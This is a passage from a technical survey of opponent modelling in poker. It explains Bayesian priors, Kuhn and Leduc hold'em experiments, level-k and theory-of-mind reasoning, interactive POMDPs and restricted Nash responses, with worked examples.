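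Even a weak prior helps to prevent this. If an opponent has bet three times and shown a winning hand each time, the observed frequency of bluffs is zero, but the posterior mean from a Beta(2, 2) prior is two sevenths, or about 29%. Calling a half-pot bet is profitable if the chance of a bluff is above 25%, so a program with this prior would call a fourth bet of that size and see the opponent's cards again.

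Kuhn's three-card game is small enough to show how to correct for the cards that stay hidden after a fold. *The Effectiveness of Opponent Modelling in a Small Imperfect Information Game* (Hoehn, 2006) gives an example in which the first player wants to know how often her opponent calls a bet when he holds the 2. If she bets with the 1, she can always tell whether he had the 2. He must hold the 2 or the 3, and he never folds the 3, so a fold means he had the 2. In Hoehn's record, he had the 2 five times after these bets and called once. If she bets with the 3, he holds the 1 or the 2. He called one of nine such bets, but he always folds the 1, so some of the eight folds must have been with the 1.

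Treating every fold as a folded 2 would give two calls in 14, or 14%. Hoehn instead assumes that half of the nine cards were 2s, as expected from the deal. That gives one call in 4.5 cases, and adding the other five cases brings the estimate to two calls in 9.5, or 21%. The assumption can be badly off in a short match. If the opponent had called three of four bets, the method would give only two hands in which he held the 2, even though he had already shown it three times. Hoehn then sets the number of folded 2s to zero, which makes the estimated calling rate 100%.

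A more careful estimate considers every way the folds could divide between 1s and 2s. Let c be his calling rate with the 2. When she bets with the 3, he calls with probability c/2 and folds with probability 1 − c/2. The probability of the whole record is therefore proportional to

c² (1 − c)⁴ (2 − c)⁸

where the factors represent the two calls, the four folds that must have been 2s, and the eight folds that could have been either card. This is largest when c is 21%, almost exactly what the simpler method gives. Hoehn compared the two methods in simulated matches and found nearly identical results against most opponents.

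### From one rate to a whole strategy

An expression like this, called a likelihood, gives the probability of what she observed if he plays in a particular way. *Bayes' Bluff* extends the idea from one calling rate to a complete strategy. To find the likelihood of a hand that reached showdown, the program multiplies the probabilities that a candidate strategy gives to each of his actions with the cards he showed. If the hand ended in a fold, the program calculates this product for every set of cards he could have held and adds the results. Each strategy's posterior, or updated probability, is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihoods of all the hands so far. The probabilities of the deal and of the program's own actions are the same for every candidate strategy, so they cancel out.

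A program can learn from an opponent's fold even though he shows no cards. Suppose he is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and he raises and then folds to another raise. The program is considering two strategies he might be using. Under both, he raises with every strong hand and never folds one, and he folds weak hands to a second raise. But he raises with 10% of weak hands under the first strategy and half of them under the second. The probability that he raises and then folds is therefore 5% under the first strategy and 25% under the second, so seeing him do it multiplies the odds that he is using the second rather than the first by five.

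Small and large games need different priors. *Bayes' Bluff* used Leduc hold'em, a six-card game with one private card for each player, one shared card and two betting rounds. Its prior for Leduc gave each decision an independent distribution, a three-action version of Beta(2, 2). In Texas hold'em a program almost never meets the same information set twice, so what it learns at one decision has to inform its predictions at others. The paper's prior for Texas hold'em generated a whole strategy from ten numbers. Five described the opponent's habits, such as how strong a hand he needs to bet, how often he plays a strong hand slowly, and how often he bluffs and folds compared with equilibrium play. The other five described the opponent's model of the program.

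Calculating the posterior over all possible strategies takes too long, so the program drew 1,000 strategies from the prior before each match and updated the probabilities of only those. It then had three ways to respond. A Bayesian best response does best on average against all 1,000 strategies, weighted by their probabilities. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) response does best against the most probable strategy. Thompson's response, based on a 1933 proposal, picks one strategy at random according to the probabilities and does best against it.

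The three responses can lead to different actions. Suppose the opponent is either a timid player who folds 75% of the time, with probability 40%, or a stubborn one who folds 35% of the time, with probability 60%. The average fold rate is 51%, so the Bayesian best response is to make a pot-sized bluff. The MAP response is chosen for the stubborn player alone, so it doesn't bluff. Thompson's response bluffs on 40% of hands, which gives up a little profit but keeps testing both possibilities, while a MAP player may never do anything that would reveal an error.

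Each pairing played 1,000 matches of 200 hands of Leduc hold'em. Against opponents drawn from the prior, the Bayesian best response, MAP and Thompson's response all won more than Vexbot's frequency counts did. MAP and Thompson's response reached a steady win rate within the first ten hands, while the Bayesian best response took longer. Against an equilibrium player, a single candidate outweighed the other 999 in fewer than 20 hands, after which the three responses were almost the same.

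This is very fast, partly because there were so few candidates. Picking the best of 1,000 strategies takes much less evidence than finding out how someone plays, and the best of them may still be a poor match. *Bayes' Bluff* also acknowledges that opponents drawn from the program's own prior are the easiest test. The advantage nearly disappeared in Texas hold'em. Over 280 matches, Thompson's response and Vexbot performed about equally well, though Thompson's response led slightly late in the match.

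### The cost of learning

A program has to learn about its opponent while playing, and its own play affects what it can learn. Hoehn studied this in Kuhn poker with a much smaller opponent model. A full description of the second player requires six probabilities, one for each of his information sets. If he never makes an obvious mistake, such as folding the 3, the program has to estimate only two of them, how often he calls with the 2 and how often he bluffs with the 1.

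In Hoehn's main experiments, the first player gathered data for a set number of hands, then played the best response to her estimates of the opponent's fixed strategy for the rest of a 200-hand match. Against one group of opponents, a perfect response would win about 0.056 units a hand. An equilibrium strategy would lose 11 units to them over the match, since the first player is at a disadvantage. By learning for about 45 hands and then switching, she made a small profit on average. Across all opponents, switching at about hand 50 beat the equilibrium result in roughly 70 to 95% of matches, compared with about half for a player who stuck to equilibrium.

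The first player's equilibrium strategies all lose the same amount to these opponents, but some are better for learning. If she uses the one that never bets, she learns nothing about how her opponent responds to a bet. The strategies that bet with a 3 at least half the time led to much better estimates.

Hoehn also tried riskier strategies that bet with every 1 and called with every 2. They produced good estimates sooner, and on average it was best to stop exploring at about hand 30. Against some opponents, they lost as much as 0.3 units a hand while the program gathered data.

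An opponent model can get worse with more data before it improves. One opponent called with 75% of his 2s and bluffed with 80% of his 1s. The program started with estimates of 50% for both, and by luck the best response to those estimates earned 0.096 units a hand out of a possible 0.1. After seven hands, unlucky observations had led the program to a bad counter-strategy in nearly a quarter of the matches. Average earnings dropped to 0.06 units a hand before they recovered. Giving the starting estimates more weight would have reduced this drop, but it would also have made wrong estimates slower to correct. When Hoehn started the program with badly wrong estimates worth two observations each, their effect had almost gone by hand 50. When they were worth 20 observations each, they still hurt its performance at hand 200 against one of the two opponents tested.

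Even after 900 hands, the estimates usually led to a good response but not always the best one, although the game had only three cards, two unknown numbers and an opponent who never changed. Hidden cards and chance are therefore enough to slow learning even in a small game, so the size of full-sized poker is only part of the reason it is hard to learn to exploit people in it.

Hoehn's other approach didn't model the opponent. The program had seven ready-made strategies: six best responses to different kinds of opponent and one equilibrium strategy. It chose between them based on how much each had won, using Exp3, a method designed for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. It learned far more slowly than the two-parameter model, even after Hoehn modified it for short matches. But a method like this doesn't require seeing the opponent's cards, and Hoehn thought it might be more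 competitive in large games, where hidden cards are a bigger obstacle.

### Searching with learned frequencies

A program can also predict an opponent's actions without working out what he does with each hand. Schauenberg (2006), in *Opponent Modelling and Search in Poker*, built one that learns from play and plans its response with expectimax search. The search looks ahead through the possible continuations of a hand. It picks the action with the highest expected value whenever the program has a decision, and averages over the possibilities whenever the opponent acts or a card is dealt. The program therefore needs to estimate how often the opponent takes each action after a given sequence of bets, and how often the program would win if that sequence ended in a showdown.

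For example, suppose the program considers betting $75 into a $100 pot on the last round. After this betting he has folded 50% of the time, called 40% and raised 10%. The program expects to win 10% of the time when he calls, and it would fold to a raise. A call then costs it $50 on average, because it pays $75 for a tenth of a $250 pot. The bet is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 − 0.1 × 75 = $22.50

and the program makes it if checking is worth less.

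Schauenberg tested the program in Leduc hold'em against simple calling and raising players and an equilibrium player. It also played two-player limit Texas hold'em against Poki and PsOpti, two programs from the same research group at the University of Alberta. PsOpti played a fixed strategy based on the equilibrium of a simplified game. A particular betting sequence is too rare in the full game to provide much data, so the program also used hands with similar betting.

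Vexbot, which Schauenberg helped to develop, searches in much the same way. Hoehn reports that it took 200 to 400 hands to start exploiting most weak rule-based programs. It typically took several thousand to model PsOpti successfully, far more than most people would play in one sitting. Vexbot had little success against strong human players, who changed their style faster than it could adapt.

### When none of the candidates is right

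A program that chooses from a fixed list of strategies has a different weakness. If the opponent's strategy isn't on the list, more data may not correct the program's estimate. Suppose the list again holds only the timid and the stubborn player, and the program starts by considering them equally likely. Its average estimate is 55%, which is also how often the opponent actually folds. After 1,000 pot-sized bets and 550 folds, the odds are almost 50,000 to 1 that he is the stubborn player, because a 35% fold rate fits this record slightly better than 75% does. The program now estimates his fold rate at 35% and stops bluffing, although each bluff into a $100 pot would earn $10 on average.

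*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* proves that the sampling methods used in *Bayes' Bluff* have this fault in general. A method is consistent if its model approaches the opponent's true strategy as the number of hands grows without limit. The Bayesian best response from a sample is inconsistent even when the opponent is fixed, comes from the known prior and plays an exact average of the sampled strategies. Unless two sampled strategies fit the data equally well, the model eventually puts almost all its probability on one of them instead of the average. Taking more samples makes it more likely that one is close to the opponent's strategy, but the number required may grow exponentially with the size of the game.

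The paper's alternative is to search all possible strategies for the one with the highest posterior probability. It describes a strategy by the probabilities of whole sequences of the opponent's actions, such as checking and then calling, rather than of each decision separately. The likelihood of any observation is then a weighted sum of these probabilities, even if several hidden cards could explain what happened. The logarithm of such a sum is concave, so the posterior has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. The program can move uphill in small steps, returning to the nearest legal strategy after each one, until it reaches the top.

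The paper proves that this method is consistent if the prior gives the opponent's true strategy a positive probability, different strategies lead to different observations, and every decision the program is trying to learn about keeps coming up. The last condition can fail if the program avoids some situations in order to exploit the opponent. Consistency only describes the long run, so it doesn't guarantee a good model after 50 hands. In the short run, the mean of the posterior would give a better response than its peak, but calculating the mean is too hard even with simple priors.

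In the experiment, the program played Kuhn poker as the first player against 100 opponents drawn from the prior, with 3,000 hands against each.

| Method | Average result per hand at the end (units) |
|---|---|
| Perfect response, with the opponent's strategy known | 0.576 |
| Search over all strategies | 0.573 |
| Bayesian best response from a sample | 0.557 |
| Thompson's response | 0.547 |
| MAP response from a sample | 0.537 |
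| Best equilibrium strategy for each opponent | 0.173 |

The new method overtook the sampling methods within the first hundred hands. The sampling methods were at a disadvantage because each had only ten candidate strategies, while *Bayes' Bluff* had used 1,000. Even so, the worst sampling method earned three times as much as the best equilibrium strategy, so most of the gain came from having any reasonable model of the opponent.

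The size of that gain depends heavily on how badly the opponents play. With this prior, players fold the winning 3 half the time on average, and few people would do that. The six second players in Hoehn's main tests made no such mistakes, and the first player could win at most 0.1 units a hand from any of them. The paper predicts that its method will scale well but doesn't test it on a larger game.

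### Choosing a kind of model

Most opponent models are frequency tables, lists of known player types, descriptions of how a player deviates from equilibrium, or neural networks trained on past hands. Programs often combine them. For example, *Bayes' Bluff* used its Texas hold'em prior to generate a list of 1,000 players whose bluffing and folding rates were fractions of the equilibrium rates.

A model based on deviations starts by assuming that the opponent plays well and changes its predictions as evidence of mistakes builds up. For the $75 bet into $100, the program could start from the break-even fold rate of 43%, the equilibrium rate in the simplest games, and give it the weight of 20 observations. Six folds in ten would raise the estimate to 49%, making a bluff worth $10 instead of the $25 that a Beta(2, 2) prior gives. Three folds in ten would lower it to 39%, for a loss of $7.50 instead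 of $12.50. Small samples therefore move the program only slightly from equilibrium, so it underestimates how often a player folds if his true rate is 70%, until it has seen many of his decisions. The program also has to choose which equilibrium to start from, because a game can have several. In Kuhn poker, for example, a first player who never bluffs may be following one of them. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* says that priors centred on an equilibrium have worked well in some applications.

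A neural network can learn from recorded hands to predict a player's next action from the cards on the table, the betting and his recent play. It learns from the records which situations are similar, so nobody has to specify this in advance. Training takes many hands, but they can come from other players, so the network can make a sensible prediction about a stranger on the first hand. That prediction describes a typical player in the records. If the opponent's habits are unusual, the network may keep predicting typical behaviour however much evidence it receives. Gaps in the records also cause errors. For example, a network that learns what players hold only from hands that reached showdown will overestimate the strength of their ranges.

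| Kind of model | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency table | About 200 observations of one situation to tell a 50% fold rate from 43% | Acts on a few chance results, or stops seeing the hands that would correct it |
| Menu of known types | As few as 20 hands to settle on one candidate | Becomes certain of the nearest type when none is right |
| Deviations from equilibrium | Few hands for small adjustments, many for large ones | Underestimates extreme players |
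| Neural network trained on histories | Many recorded hands from other players, then few from the opponent | Predicts typical behaviour for an unusual player |

The menu and the network have an advantage in a match of a few hundred hands, because most of what they need is prepared before play begins. Over many thousands of hands, a frequency table or the search over all strategies is safer, because either can eventually describe a player nobody anticipated.

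All of this assumes that the opponent keeps playing in the same way. A common way to allow for change is to give old observations less weight. For example, a program might multiply the weight of every earlier observation by 0.98 each time the opponent faces the bet again. If he started folding much more often, the program's estimate would show the change within a few dozen bets. However, the weighted record never provides more information than about 100 ordinary observations, so the margin of error on a fold rate near one half stays at about ten percentage points. However long they play, the program can't reliably distinguish an opponent who folds 50% of the time from one who folds 43%.

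## How far should a bluffer reason about what the opponent thinks?

An opponent's fold rate describes his past decisions, but he decides whether to call by estimating how often the bluffer bluffs, and that estimate can change before his fold rate does. In the one-bet game, the pot is $100, the bet is $100, and the bluffer holds a certain winner half the time. Suppose the opponent believes that she bets every winner and 30% of her worthless hands. He then expects 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of her bets to be bluffs. Calling breaks even when one third of her bets are bluffs, so he folds. He would call if he thought she bluffed with more than half of her worthless hands.

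Suppose his 30% estimate has the weight of ten observations and he sees her cards after every hand, even when he folds. She bluffs with her next five worthless hands, and his estimate rises to 36%, 42%, 46%, 50% and finally 53%. He folds to all five bluffs, assuming he folds when calling and folding are worth the same. By then he thinks 35% of her bets are bluffs, so he will call the next one. A program that starts from a Beta(2, 2) prior and counts only those five folds would put his fold probability at 78% and bluff again.

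### One step ahead

A bluffer can try to work out what her opponent expects, but he can do the same. Suppose she never bluffs. He notices and folds to every bet, so she starts bluffing with every weak hand. He then calls every bet, and she stops bluffing.

| Her worthless hands | His response to a bet | Her average per hand | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bets | Always folds | $50 | She does |
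| Always bets | Always folds | $100 | He does |
| Always bets | Always calls | $50 | She does |
| Never bets | Always calls | $100 | He does |

The next change after the last row returns the players to the first row. Further reasoning repeats the cycle without bringing them any closer to the equilibrium, which is worth $75 to her.

A bluffer does best when she reasons exactly one step further than her opponent actually does. If he always folds because he thinks she never bluffs, she earns $100 by always bluffing. If she assumes he foresees this, she expects a call, doesn't bluff, and earns $50, the same as if she hadn't thought about him at all. A player who chooses between always and never bluffing therefore has to be right more than half the time to beat the equilibrium. If she is right 60% of the time, she averages $80.

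*Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) argues that if players can reason only to a limited depth, each has to estimate the other's depth to respond well. The main models differ in how they describe that depth and in what a program has to estimate.

### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

Level-k reasoning is the simplest formal version of the chain. A level-0 player follows some fixed rule, and everyone else assumes that the opponent is one level lower:

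strategy at level k = best response to the strategy at level k − 1.

If a level-0 bettor never bluffs, a level-1 caller always folds, a level-2 bettor always bluffs and a level-3 caller always calls. A level-5 caller folds again. Callers at each level fold with a probability of either 0 or 1, so the bluffer has to estimate how likely her opponent is to be at each level. If she thinks there is a 60% chance he is at level 1 and a 40% chance he is at level 3, the fold probability is 60% and a pot-sized bluff into a $100 pot is worth $20.

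In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players who take k steps of reasoning follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

A player who takes k steps knows the relative shares of the shallower players but thinks nobody else reasons as far as she does. Her belief that an opponent takes h steps, for h below k, is

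g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)].

Researchers estimate only one number, τ, by choosing the value that makes the recorded choices most likely. Camerer and colleagues found that values between 1 and 2 explained results from nearly 100 games, and they suggest 1.5 as a default. In the model, very deep reasoning also brings little benefit, because as k grows, players who take k and k + 1 steps come to hold almost the same beliefs and make the same choices.

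To get a fold probability, a program works out what callers do at each step and averages the results, weighted by the share of players at each step. This requires an assumption about how step-0 players behave. Camerer and colleagues assume they choose at random, so in the one-bet game they would bet half of their winners and half of their worthless hands. Step 0 could equally be an honest bettor who bets all her winners and never bluffs. If τ = 1.5 and players choose at random between actions of equal value, the callers behave as follows.

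| Steps of reasoning | Share of callers | If step-0 bettors are random | If step-0 bettors are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | Call half the time | Call half the time |
| 1 | 33% | Call | Fold |
| 2 | 25% | Call | Fold |
| 3 or more | 19% | Fold | Call |
| Fold probability | | 30% | 70% |

If the step-0 bettor bets at random, half of those bets are bluffs, so callers who reason one step call. Bettors who reason two steps expect those calls and stop bluffing, but only callers who reason at least three steps account for this. If the step-0 bettor is honest instead, every decision from step 1 upwards is reversed. A pot-sized bluff loses about $40 on average when the step-0 bettor is random and earns about $40 when that bettor is honest, although the average number of reasoning steps, τ, is the same in both cases. An estimate of how deeply people reason is therefore of little use to a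 bluffer unless she also knows how they expect a naive player to act.

### Quantal response

In the cognitive hierarchy, a caller who thinks a call loses one cent behaves exactly like one who thinks it loses $90. Quantal response models make better actions more likely but not certain. In the usual logit form,

probability of calling = 1 / (1 + e^(−λD))

where D is the value of calling minus the value of folding, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to the difference. If λ is 0 he calls half the time, and if it is very large he almost always picks the better action.

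The caller who believes that 23% of bets are bluffs expects to lose $31 by calling. With λ = 0.02 per dollar, he folds 65% of the time, so a pot-sized bluff earns $30. With λ = 0.1, he folds 96% of the time. A program can estimate λ from his past decisions, but it also needs an estimate of his beliefs, because D depends on them.

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) assumes that both players make errors of this kind and that each has correct beliefs about how often the other makes them. With λ = 0.02 in the one-bet game, she bets 75% of her winners and 44% of her worthless hands. Bluffs are then 37% of her bets, so he folds only 44% of the time and a bluff loses about $11 on average. As errors become rarer, the result approaches an ordinary equilibrium. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends the method to games in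 which players act in turn, such as poker.

Camerer and colleagues point out that players above step 0 in their hierarchy respond perfectly to mistaken beliefs, whereas quantal response players have correct beliefs but make errors in acting on them. Real players probably make both kinds of mistake. A good fit to past data is only weak evidence for quantal response. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, without further assumptions about the errors, the model can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game where players choose simultaneously. A program that uses the model should therefore be tested on hands that were not used to fit it.

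### Learners who model learners

The k-ToM models in *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) predict how a caller's belief will change after he sees a bluff. ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer another agent's beliefs and intentions and predict its actions from them, and k is the depth of the reasoning. The cognitive hierarchy and quantal response models don't predict this change. They describe a population, or a player whose beliefs have settled.

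A 0-ToM player tracks how often the opponent takes an action and allows for the rate to drift. He stores his estimate p as log-odds m, meaning the logarithm of p/(1 − p), together with a variance v that measures his uncertainty. After an observation a, which is 1 if the opponent took the action and 0 if not, he updates both:

new v = 1 / [1/(v + σ) + p(1 − p)]

new m = m + (new v)(a − p)

Here σ is the volatility, or how quickly he thinks the opponent changes. The larger it is, the more he relies on recent observations. He then chooses an action using the logit rule, with 1/λ now called the temperature.

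A 1-ToM player assumes that she faces a 0-ToM player. She estimates his volatility and temperature from his choices, uses them to reconstruct his current beliefs, and predicts his next action. Suppose a 0-ToM caller starts with a bluffing estimate of 30% and a variance of 1, and has a volatility of 0.1 and a temperature of $20. A 1-ToM bettor who has learned these values predicts that he will fold 82% of the time, ignoring a small correction for his uncertainty. She lowers her prediction to 59% after he has seen one bluff and to 41% after two, so she should bluff twice and then stop.

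Players at level 2 and above don't know which lower level they are facing. They give each level a probability, update it after every hand as *Bayes' Bluff* does with its candidate strategies, and use these probabilities to weight the levels' predictions into a single fold probability. For example, a 2-ToM bettor might think her opponent equally likely to be a 0-ToM caller, who would fold 80% of the time, or a 1-ToM caller, who expects her to exploit his folds and would fold only 20% of the time. She would then forecast a 50% chance of a fold. If he folds, the probability that he is 0-ToM rises to 80%, and her next forecast is 68% if neither type has changed its behaviour.

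### Interactive POMDPs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of planning when part of the situation is hidden. The planner assigns a probability to each possible state, updates the probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the highest expected value over the rest of the game. An ordinary POMDP can represent an opponent only as noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) introduced interactive POMDPs, which add a model of the opponent to the hidden state. The model can be a simple rule, such as a fixed calling rate, or a rational player with their own beliefs and preferences.

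The planner's fold probability is an average over these models:

f = sum over models of P(model) × P(fold | model).

After each hand, the bluffer updates the probability she assigns to each model of her opponent. She also updates the models themselves by working out what he saw and how it would have changed his beliefs.

Suppose a bettor considers two types of caller equally likely. One folds 40% of the time regardless of what she does. The other reasons about her play. He estimates that she bluffs 30% of the time, gives that estimate the weight of only two observations, and plays his best response to it, which is to fold. She therefore forecasts a 70% chance of a fold (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 100%). If she bluffs and the caller folds, the probability that he is the type who reasons about her play rises to 71%.

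Her next forecast depends on whether he saw her cards, although a simple count would give the same forecast either way. If she showed the bluff, the reasoning caller's estimate is now 53% and he will call, so the fold probability is 11%. If she kept her cards hidden, he has learned very little and will still fold, so the fold probability is 83%.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that planning with models of the opponent's reasoning does at least as well as treating the opponent as noise, and usually better, if one of the planner's models is correct. But a planner that considers M models at each level and reasons through l levels has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). With ten models per level, three levels require solving about 1,000. Even one POMDP can be very hard to solve, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP with an unlimited number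 of rounds.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation needed to track what everyone believes by using a random sample of the possible beliefs at each level. Their method doesn't reduce the number of plans to compare. Reasoning without limit wouldn't solve the problem either, because the planner would have to model an opponent who was modelling the planner, including this same calculation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting contradiction to the halting problem in computer science. Any real program has to stop at some depth, and it may then fail to predict an opponent who reasons further.

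### Does greater depth pay?

The best evidence comes from hide-and-seek, in which a hider picks one of two places and a seeker wins by guessing which. The one-bet game is similar if the bluffer must either always or never bluff and her opponent must either always or never call. He wins if he calls when she always bluffs or folds when she never does, and she wins otherwise.

Devaine and colleagues simulated all 25 pairings of players from 0-ToM to 4-ToM. They ran each pairing 500 times and compared the results after 512 rounds. Whenever the two players' levels differed, the player with the higher level won. A 1-ToM player predicted a 0-ToM opponent very well, while the 0-ToM player was almost always wrong about the 1-ToM player's next move.

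However, the deeper player's margin was largest when she was one level above her opponent, and it shrank as the gap grew. A 4-ToM player has to work out which of four levels she is facing as well as how that opponent learns, so her predictions are less accurate than those of a player who assumes the right level from the start. When both players had the same depth, each usually concluded that the other was one level lower, and their predictions were no better than chance.

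Other simulations favour a moderate depth of reasoning. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) compared players who reasoned at different depths in four competitive games. According to *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017), their work shows that players who reason about the opponent's beliefs earn more than those who don't, and that players who also consider what the opponent thinks they believe earn more still. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) found diminishing returns beyond that second level in a trading simulation.

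Reasoning about how opponents see the bluffer doesn't always help. In *HARBOR* (2025), language models bid against each other. Giving a bidder its rivals' true personas raised its profit rate from 23.45% to 26.18%, but adding a prediction of how the rivals saw the bidder did not reliably increase profits.

### The case for a simple learner

A program may do just as well by counting the opponent's recent actions. If the opponent never adapts, 0-ToM has the right model from the start, and a player who reasons more deeply can at best arrive at the same model and may arrive at a wrong one. In the simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, players who reasoned three steps deep became suspicious of opponents who were acting at random and treated them as sophisticated deceivers. A poker player who reasons this way will mistake careless bets for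 planned ones.

"Influence learning" adds little computation to simple counting but gets some of the benefit of deeper reasoning. It tracks how often the opponent takes each action, then corrects for how the player's own last action is likely to have changed those frequencies. It has no explicit model of the opponent's beliefs. *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* (Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau, 2020) reports that in simulated competitive games, influence learning beats 0-ToM but loses to every k-ToM player from level 1 up.

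A simple learner does well only until it meets an opponent who models it, because the regularity that makes its estimates reliable also makes its next action easy to predict. People have this problem too. *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) reports an experiment in which 26 people played 60-round games against k-ToM programs. When participants thought they were choosing between slot machines, they tended to copy the program's last action and repeat their own, and they lost to 1-ToM and 2-ToM. When they thought they were playing hide-and-seek against other players, they alternated more and came out slightly ahead overall. The differences were small. On average, participants made about two more correct than incorrect guesses per game in the hide-and-seek version, and about one fewer in the slot-machine version.

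How much of this carries over to poker is uncertain. A hide-and-seek player sees the opponent's choice after every round, so 60 rounds give 60 clean observations. In poker, a fold usually leaves both players' cards hidden, so neither player can easily work out what the other believes. Hoehn's program needed about 50 hands to estimate only two fixed probabilities. Estimating an opponent's depth of reasoning, learning speed and starting beliefs from poker hands would take longer, and all three may change in the meantime.

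For a short match, this favours a program that reasons one level above a simple learner and assigns some probability to the opponent not learning at all. Such a program would predict that an opponent who has just seen two bluffs is more likely to call. That is the most useful prediction these models make, and it doesn't require a deeper model of the opponent. Against an opponent who reasons as far as the program does, its forecasts would be little better than guesses, and it would do as well to play the equilibrium strategy.

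## How much should be risked on a model that may be wrong?

A player has to leave the equilibrium strategy to profit fully from an opponent's habits, and she can then lose money if her model of him is wrong. In the one-bet game, with its $100 pot and $100 bet, equilibrium play earns the bettor $75 a hand whatever her opponent does. If she believes that he calls 70% of the time, her best response is to stop bluffing, because bluffs would lose money against him.

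If she bluffs with a share b of her worthless hands and he calls at rate c, her average is

50 + 50c + b(50 − 100c).

| Worthless hands she bluffs with | He calls 70% of the time | He always folds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $85 | $50 |
| A quarter | $80 | $62.50 |
| Half (equilibrium) | $75 | $75 |

She gains $10 a hand by never bluffing if the model is right, but loses $25 a hand if he always folds. If q is the probability that the model is right, she should stop bluffing when 10q exceeds 25(1 − q), which means q must be above 25/35, or about 0.71. Bluffing with a quarter of her worthless hands halves both the gain and the loss, so the threshold stays the same.

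The worst case for her is that he always folds. If he actually calls half the time, she averages $75 without bluffing, and the mistake costs her nothing. The 0.71 threshold therefore suits a player who has no idea how her model might be wrong and prepares for the worst case.

### Restricted Nash response

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) applied the same reasoning to whole games. Its method, the restricted Nash response, has four steps.

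1. Choose p, the probability that the opponent follows the model.
2. Set up a modified game in which each hand starts with a hidden coin toss. With probability p, the opponent has to play the model's strategy for the whole hand. Otherwise he can play however he likes. Only he knows the result of the toss.
3. Find an equilibrium of the modified game, for example with CFR.
4. Play the unrestricted player's side of that equilibrium in the real game.

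If p is 0, the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model. In the one-bet game, she keeps her equilibrium strategy for most values in between. When p is 0.6, the forced calls cover 42% of her bets. He can bring the total to 50% by calling a fifth of the time when he is free to choose, so she has no reason to change her strategy. Once p exceeds 5/7, the same threshold as 25/35, the forced calls alone (0.7p) cover more than half of her bets. He then calls too often even if he always folds when he is free, so she stops bluffing completely.

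The change is sudden because every dollar she risks in this game adds the same 40 cents of possible gain. Full poker has many situations, some of which offer a better return on risk than others. Suppose the one-bet game has three equally likely versions, and both players know which one they are in. According to her model, he calls 90% of the time in the first, 70% in the second and 60% in the third.

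| Value of p | Where she stops bluffing | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/9 | Nowhere | $0 | $0 |
| 5/9 to 5/7 | First version | $6.67 | $8.33 |
| 5/7 to 5/6 | First and second | $10.00 | $16.67 |
| Above 5/6 | All three | $11.67 | $25.00 |

Taking the first third of the risk yields more than half of the gain. With thousands of situations, the steps are so small that a plot of gain against risk looks like a curve. Johanson and colleagues plotted such curves for two-player limit hold'em and found that a program could avoid most of the possible loss by giving up a little of the profit it would make if the opponent played as modelled.

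They also proved that a restricted Nash response earns at least as much against the model as any other strategy that is no more exploitable. When the opponent in the modified game is free to choose his play, he picks whatever hurts the restricted response most, so a rival strategy that is no more exploitable would do at least as well in those hands. If the rival also earned more against the model, it would do better in the modified game overall, which is impossible because the restricted response is already a best response there.

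Their experiment used seven poker programs. For each one, they recorded hands (typically 5 million), built a frequency model in a simplified version of the game, and computed both a best response and a restricted response. They chose p so that the restricted response could lose about 10 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) to a perfect opponent in the simplified game. Every response then played against all seven programs and an equilibrium program called CFR5. The table gives results for four of the targets, in bb/100.

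| Target | CFR5 against the target | Best response against the target | Restricted response against the target | Best response, average of all eight | Restricted response, average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 9.3 | 217.0 | 58.2 | −14.2 | 7.8 |
| A80 | 4.1 | 104.8 | 29.3 | −14.8 | 4.6 |
| PsOpti4 | 3.6 | 13.7 | 8.5 | −12.9 | 4.3 |
| S2298 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 5.4 |

A60 is so weak that its best response won almost three times what a player loses by folding every hand. That response lost to all seven of the other programs. Each of the other six best responses lost even to A60, which shows how badly a strategy can fail against an opponent it wasn't designed for. The restricted responses were much steadier, but they didn't always improve on equilibrium play. Three of the seven averaged less against the same field than CFR5, which averaged 5.6 bb/100.

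In a second test, a program chose between four of these responses during 1,000-hand matches, based on how well each was doing. Against two competition programs that had not been used to build the responses, the restricted versions won more than CFR5, while the best responses did poorly. This test is more realistic because a player seldom has a model of the exact opponent she will meet.

### Data-biased response

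Using a single value of p means treating every prediction in the model as equally reliable, even though a program may have seen an opponent's first decision in a hand thousands of times and a certain last-round decision only twice. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that this weakens the restricted response. They tested it against Orange, an overaggressive program that a perfect opponent could beat by only 2.8 bb/100 in their simplified game.

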